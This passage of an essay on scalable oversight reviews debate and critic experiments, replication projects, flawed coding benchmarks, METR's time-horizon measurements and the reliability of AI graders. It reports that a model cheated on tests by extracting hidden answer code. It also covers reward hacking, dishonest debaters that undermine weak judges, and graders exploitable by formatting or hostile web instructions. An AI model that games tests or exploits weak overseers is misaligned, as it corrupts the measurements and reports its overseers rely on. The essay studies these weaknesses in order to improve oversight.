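| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems the proposer solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
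| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. A good critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail.

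In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. These judges also checked answers much less often once a critic had given its opinion, which they treated as testimony. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it can recognise errors that the judge misses and the judge then verifies them. They warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

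Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave almost all the benefit. In theory, debate helps by narrowing a dispute over many rounds, but these experiments provide no evidence that current models do this. The models hadn't been trained to debate, however, and training might teach them to use the later rounds better. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task properly.

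### Letting the systems settle it themselves

A debater who is assigned the wrong answer has to defend it even after seeing the mistake. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let two strong models that disagree about a question switch to each other's answer in any round. The models look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. A weaker model, acting as judge, then reads the discussion and gives the final answer. On three sets of expert-level questions with answer keys, judges were right 62.1% of the time after these discussions, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debates.

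The gain could come from the models reaching agreement, even if the judge gets no better at judging arguments. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one of the two models starts with the right answer. By the end of the debate, both have adopted the right answer in 45% of cases and the wrong one in 20%, and they still disagree in 35%. A judge who accepts any agreement and otherwise guesses between the two answers will be right in 62.5% of cases (45% plus half of 35%). The same judge would be right in 50% of cases if neither model could change its answer.

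This makes the judge dependent on the models' honesty. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that dishonest models would undermine both methods to a similar degree. But if the model with the wrong answer never concedes, while the honest one still concedes in 20% of cases, a judge who guesses when neither concedes would be right only 40% of the time, which is worse than after a debate. Agreement is also weak evidence when models share errors, as the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested often did.

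### Questions without an answer key

In each of these experiments, researchers could identify the mistakes because somebody already had the answers. Parrish, Khan, Carro and Jiang also used the answers to give the judge a choice between a right answer and a wrong one, but both sides of a dispute about an open problem may be wrong. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a verdict on one proposed answer, but they used tasks that a program could mark, where a judge is least needed. Ought's question came closest to one that only people can settle, so its answer key was less certain.

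A judge also can't settle an open question as easily by checking simple facts. Disputes are easiest to narrow when they end in something the judge can check, such as an invoice, a quotation or an input that makes a program fail. A dispute about whether a new AI system will behave safely may end in a question such as whether a test resembles real use, and experts can disagree about that even when they agree on the facts.

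Researchers can still look for some errors without knowing the answers. They could run each debate twice with different judges, and have the two AI systems swap sides the second time. If the same system won both times, the judges would have reached opposite conclusions, and at least one verdict would be wrong. If this happened often, it would show that the verdicts depended on which system argued each side. The test would miss errors where the judges shared a mistaken belief and gave the same wrong verdict both times.

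## Whether experiments, tests and AI graders escape human judgement

An experiment can expose a mistaken belief that all the judges share and that debate might never correct. In the 1980s, heart specialists knew that people with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and that some drugs suppressed those beats. Many of them therefore prescribed the drugs to save lives. A large trial then admitted only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, and gave them either one of two such drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

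Both premises were true and the argument had convinced experts, but the drugs were killing people. People who favour experiments as ground truth point out that the number of deaths didn't depend on how persuasive anyone found the argument. An AI system would not have changed that number by writing 20 arguments for the drugs and submitting the best one.

Checking predictions against outcomes can correct judges in the same way. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models about scientific advances that became public after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.4 correctly chose which of four approaches would lead to an advance 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But it was right only 49.1% of the time about whether an advance would happen by a given date, which is no better than guessing.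 Someone who read only its scientific reasoning could easily have trusted its forecasts too much.

Even this answer key contains some judgement. Wu and colleagues used software to turn published results into questions, and to alter some of the results so that the right answer was "no". Another program removed questions that seemed unfair or unclear. When people reviewed a random sample, they agreed with that program on 93.7% of the yes-or-no questions it had kept, so a few answers in the key are probably wrong.

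### What a failed prediction refutes

A theory seldom predicts anything without other assumptions. If a theory and an assumption together imply an observation, and the observation doesn't occur, it follows only that at least one of the two is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all our beliefs, including mathematics and logic.

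By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated. Their calculation relied on Newton's theory of gravity and the assumption that they knew of every large body nearby. Urbain Le Verrier thought the assumption was wrong. He worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position.

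Le Verrier later found that Mercury's orbit was also turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. He again blamed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades, and some thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm that it existed. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity explained the discrepancy without another planet, so this time Newton's theory was at fault.

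How much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose an astronomer was 99% sure of Newton's theory and 60% sure that there was no unknown planet, and that the prediction would succeed only if both beliefs were right. If the beliefs are independent, the prediction had a 40.6% chance of failing. After it fails, the chance that Newton was wrong is 0.01 ÷ 0.406, or about 2.5%. If the astronomer had been 90% sure that there was no unknown planet, the chance that Newton was wrong would be about 9%.

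Duhem's point doesn't mean that people can blame whatever they like for long. Le Verrier explained each discrepancy with a new claim that others could check with a telescope, and one of the two claims failed. But the right explanation for Mercury took more than 50 years to find, and until then astronomers had to judge whether to keep looking for a planet or doubt the theory.

### When the result is also the test of the instrument

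In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that two large aluminium cylinders, one in Maryland and one near Chicago, had repeatedly vibrated at the same moment. He thought they were detecting gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Either Weber's detectors were picking up noise or the other detectors didn't work.

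Harry Collins, a sociologist who interviewed the physicists, saw in this dispute a circular problem that he called the experimenters' regress. People can tell whether a detector works only by checking that it gives the right result, but they need a working detector to find out what the right result is. In his account, data and logic weren't enough to end the dispute. Physicists also relied on their opinions of one another's competence, and one forceful critic persuaded many of them that Weber was wrong.

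Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that Weber's critics had good evidence that did not depend on the disputed result. They had fed pulses of known energy into their detectors, and the detectors had registered them. Some also analysed their own data by Weber's method and still found no waves. Most damagingly, Weber had reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and another group's, but the two groups had recorded the time in different time zones, so the signals he had matched were about four hours apart.

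Collins answered that an artificial pulse is a fair test only if it resembles a real wave, and nobody had yet seen a real wave. Franklin agreed that physicists had to use judgement but thought they had used it reasonably. The mistake about time zones supports Franklin more strongly than the pulses do. Whatever gravitational waves look like, a method that finds "simultaneous" signals four hours apart must be detecting something else.

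Physicists have since made such tests much harder to dispute. In 2010 a few members of the LIGO project secretly added a fake signal to its detectors. Their colleagues found it, analysed it for months and wrote a paper before learning it was fake. The signal served the same purpose as the errors Godlee and Schroter planted in medical papers. In 2015 LIGO detected a real gravitational wave, far too weak for Weber's cylinders to have registered.

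### What researchers find when they repeat experiments

If one experiment may be wrong, researchers can repeat it. Several large projects have done this for published findings:

| Project | What researchers repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies | 36% again gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 experiments | 62% again gave a significant result in the same direction |
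| Cancer biology, 2021 | 50 experiments from 23 papers | The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original |
| Brazilian biomedicine, 2025 | Several dozen experiments | 15% to 45% succeeded, depending on the criterion |
| SCORE (social and behavioural science), 2026 | Claims from 164 papers | About half of the papers held up |

Journals had accepted all of the original papers, so the projects revealed mistakes that referees had missed or could not have seen. That supports the empirical position. But people had to decide what counts as a successful repetition. In the 2015 project, the teams judged 39% of their repetitions successful. The original effect fell within the new study's margin of error in 47% of cases. When researchers combined the old and new data, 68% of the effects were statistically significant.

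Critics led by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert also argued that some of the new studies differed too much from the originals. In one original study, Israelis imagined the consequences of military service, but in the new study Americans imagined the consequences of a honeymoon. The critics noted that about 60% of the repetitions succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the plan, compared with about 15% of the others. This is another case of Collins's circle, because a failed repetition might refute the original finding or might just be a bad repetition.

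Researchers escaped this circularity by testing whether differences in method had caused the replications to fail. In a 2020 project called Many Labs 5, they took ten of the disputed studies, asked experts to review improved plans in advance, and ran both the old and the improved versions. The effects were about equally small in both, so differences in method explained little of the failure in these ten cases, though they may explain more in others.

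People can also be good at guessing which findings will fail. In the 2018 project, researchers traded bets on each experiment before anyone repeated it. On average they expected 63% of the experiments to succeed, which was almost exactly right, and their bets distinguished the successes from the failures well. We know their judgement was good only because somebody then repeated the experiments.

### Tests that reject correct programs

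Computer programs seem easier to test than drugs or theories. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of each problem and writes a fix, and a computer runs tests the model has not seen. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Either the models had reached their limits or some of the tests were wrong.

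OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, 27.6% of the set. These were the ones that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, so it rejects any program that solves the problem with a function of another name.
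- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request. One description covers a single fault, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.
- The other 5.1% had faults of various kinds.

OpenAI audited only the problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% is a share of those problems. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest solution could pass those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%, so the best models had little room left to improve.

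GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, a correct program could fail because the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, but the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had such a setting. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the original problems or fixes from their training, so a model could pass by repeating a fix it had already seen.

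The computer ran every test as written. The mistakes came from people's earlier decisions about what would count as a correct fix. The original programmers had written the tests to check their own fix and had no reason to allow for every other solution.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken tasks, while a separate team of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The best models score 80.3% on the benchmark, so if 70% of its tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of that score come from broken tasks.

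The two teams' figures differ partly because they judged the tests differently. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks was tests that check too little and so accept incomplete fixes, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI also has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, but readers can check some of the faults themselves. For example, anyone can see that one task's description doesn't mention `get_annotation`.

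### One model and three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It records how long skilled people take over each task, then estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's time horizon. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. METR (2026) gives three estimates:

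| How METR treated attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates use the same attempts, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest because each depends on a different judgement about what cheating shows about the model's ability. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts that as a success, it credits the model with work the model did not do, but if it counts it as a failure, it may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts would be reasonable if the model had cheated on tasks at random, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter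 most.

METR also had to decide which attempts were cheating. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task doesn't allow, so the result depends on how carefully somebody wrote the rules. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* adds that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, which makes any estimate above 16 hours unstable.

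METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That argument is reasonable, but people still have to judge it. The measurements do rule out some conclusions, such as that the model can only manage tasks of a few minutes.

More data doesn't always narrow the range of interpretations. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November 2026, says that much of the evidence Anthropic later removed from the published version "had multiple plausible interpretations". Outsiders can't judge that evidence themselves, so they have to rely on the people who saw it.

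### How people check an AI grader

For answers that no program can test, developers increasingly use an AI grader, a language model that judges another model's output. Expert reviewers are expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) mentions cancer specialists who charge up to $500 an hour. An AI grader can read thousands of answers for much less, but developers first need to know how good its verdicts are.

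Researchers usually check an AI grader by comparing its scores with human scores, which they treat as the ground truth. To measure the agreement exactly, they would need human scores for every answer, which is the work the grader was supposed to save. Unell and colleagues therefore look for a small sample in which the grader agrees with other AI models about as much as it does over the whole set, and ask people to score only that sample. This took 32.5% fewer human scores than a random sample. People still have to score the chosen answers, and the result measures how closely the grader matches their judgements, including their mistakes.

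High agreement can also hide errors. If a grader gave every essay one point too many, its scores would correlate perfectly with the human ones, but some essays that deserved to fail would pass. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four graders on small samples from four benchmarks. On student essays marked from 1 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores correlated at 0.935 with the expected ones. When another model reworded the essays without changing their meaning, Gemini gave the expected score only 40% of the time.

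In a 2023 study, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 and human raters which of two chatbot answers was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4 was as good as another human rater at predicting which answer people prefer.

Predicting preferences is different from recognising correct answers. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, compare small graders on one benchmark where the right verdict is the preferred answer and another where it is the correct one. Some of these graders, called agentic, can run code, look things up or divide the checking between several models:

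| Grader | Agentic | Score on preferred answers | Score on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Yes | 89.1% | 66.7% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Yes | 82.9% | 44.8% |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | 68.9% | 45.5% |
| Think-RM | No | 86.0% | 64.6% |
| RRM | No | 82.2% | 67.0% |
| RM-R1 | No | 80.1% | 67.7% |

All six graders do worse on correct answers, though those questions may also be harder. You and colleagues conclude that the comparison shows "no uniform agentic advantage". They add that these benchmarks, which provide fixed pairs of answers, only partly test whether a grader can find missing evidence.

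Graders improve much more when they get evidence they lacked. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system found three relevant passages but answered that they didn't contain the cost. A grader that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it could also read the passages, it found a price per square foot in the first one.

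Across three graders, access to the source raised balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates described in the background section) from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Using a grader that cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest did not make up for a missing source. Kumar and colleagues also found that the most relevant 11% of a source was almost as useful as all of it.

A badly informed grader can even make answers worse. In one experiment by the company Hosho, a model revised its answers after feedback from a grader that couldn't see the instructions, and the share of instructions that the answers followed fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%, and giving it a complete and accurate list of the faults raised it to 90%. Most of the study's numerical predictions failed, so these measurements are stronger evidence than the theory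 behind them.

Retrieval and tools therefore help a grader if they supply the material an answer must be consistent with. In the house example, anyone can see that this material is the three passages. If the answer were an argument about whether an AI system is safe, people would have to judge which evidence was relevant before a grader could check the argument against it. Tools also introduce new ways to fail. You et al. warn that a grader can check the wrong claim, misread a result or follow hostile instructions on a web page.

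AI graders have biases too. They tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers written by the model doing the grading. In tests by Dev and colleagues, extra spaces and blank lines disrupted grading more than rewording did on two of the three benchmarks where the researchers tried both. The researchers also edited records of AI agents' work to include rule violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16. If developers train a model against such a grader, training will favour answers that exploit these weaknesses, as it does with a human judge.

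### What consistency checks can find

Blank lines don't make an essay better or worse, so if a grader changes its verdict when somebody adds them, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. This is a consistency check, like the search for wiggle room in argument networks.

Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge pairs of similar answers twice, reversing the order the second time. It gave consistent verdicts on only 65% of the pairs. When its verdicts were inconsistent, it usually favoured whichever answer came first.

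Probabilities allow a more exact check, without waiting to see what happens. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that regulators will approve a drug by 2030 and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that they won't. The right probabilities, whatever they are, must add up to 100%, but the model's add up to 120%. Its two errors therefore add up to 20 percentage points, so at least one of its answers is wrong by 10 points or more.

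If the two answers had been 70% and 30%, this check would have found no inconsistency, but the model could still be badly wrong. A forecaster who gives every disaster a 0% chance of happening and a 100% chance of not happening is also consistent. The grader that saw no passages was consistent too, giving the same wrong verdict about the house three times in a row.

Consistency can still be a useful early sign of accuracy. In 2024 Daniel Paleka and colleagues found that AI forecasters that contradicted themselves less often also tended to be more accurate, though they could only establish this link once the outcomes were known. The link may also weaken if developers train models for consistency, because a model can learn to be consistently wrong.

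### Which claims get quick feedback

All of these methods work best when somebody can soon find out whether a claim was true. The time this takes varies enormously:

| Claim | When people could know the outcome | What they would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| This program crashes if the file is empty | In seconds | Whether the crash matters |
| The central bank will raise interest rates next month | In weeks | Very little, if the question is clear |
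| This drug prevents deaths after a heart attack | After years of trials | Whether the patients in the trial resemble other patients |
| This AI system will behave safely in wide use | Perhaps only after it has caused harm | Whether the tests resemble real use |
| AI will have made most people better off by 2075 | In about 50 years | What counts as better off, and what would have happened without AI |
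| A perfect copy of a person's mind would be the same person | Never | The whole argument |

Training follows the same pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has improved models most in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks benchmarks have misled people because they favour tidy tasks that a program can mark over the messier work people do in practice.

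METR has begun to test some of this messier work. The new tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) include designing an evaluation of AI systems and scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. The first of these results is the staff's own judgement.

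For long-run forecasts, researchers can at least look at a forecaster's record on shorter-term questions. By the usual statistical standard, it takes about 150 independent yes-or-no questions to have an 80% chance of showing that a forecaster who is right 60% of the time is doing better than guessing. Researchers could collect that many answers within a year if the questions are about next month, but answers to questions about 2075 will come too late for anyone who has to decide now. People would have to argue that skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones, and accepting that argument depends on human judgement.

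Philosophical arguments don't provide even a delayed record of who was right. Experiments can test a factual premise, such as a claim about how memory works, and a proof assistant can check whether the conclusion follows. But suppose two people accept all the facts about a perfect copy of someone's mind, and one thinks the copy is the same person while the other thinks it is a new person. They would predict the same result for every experiment, so no experiment could show which of them is right.
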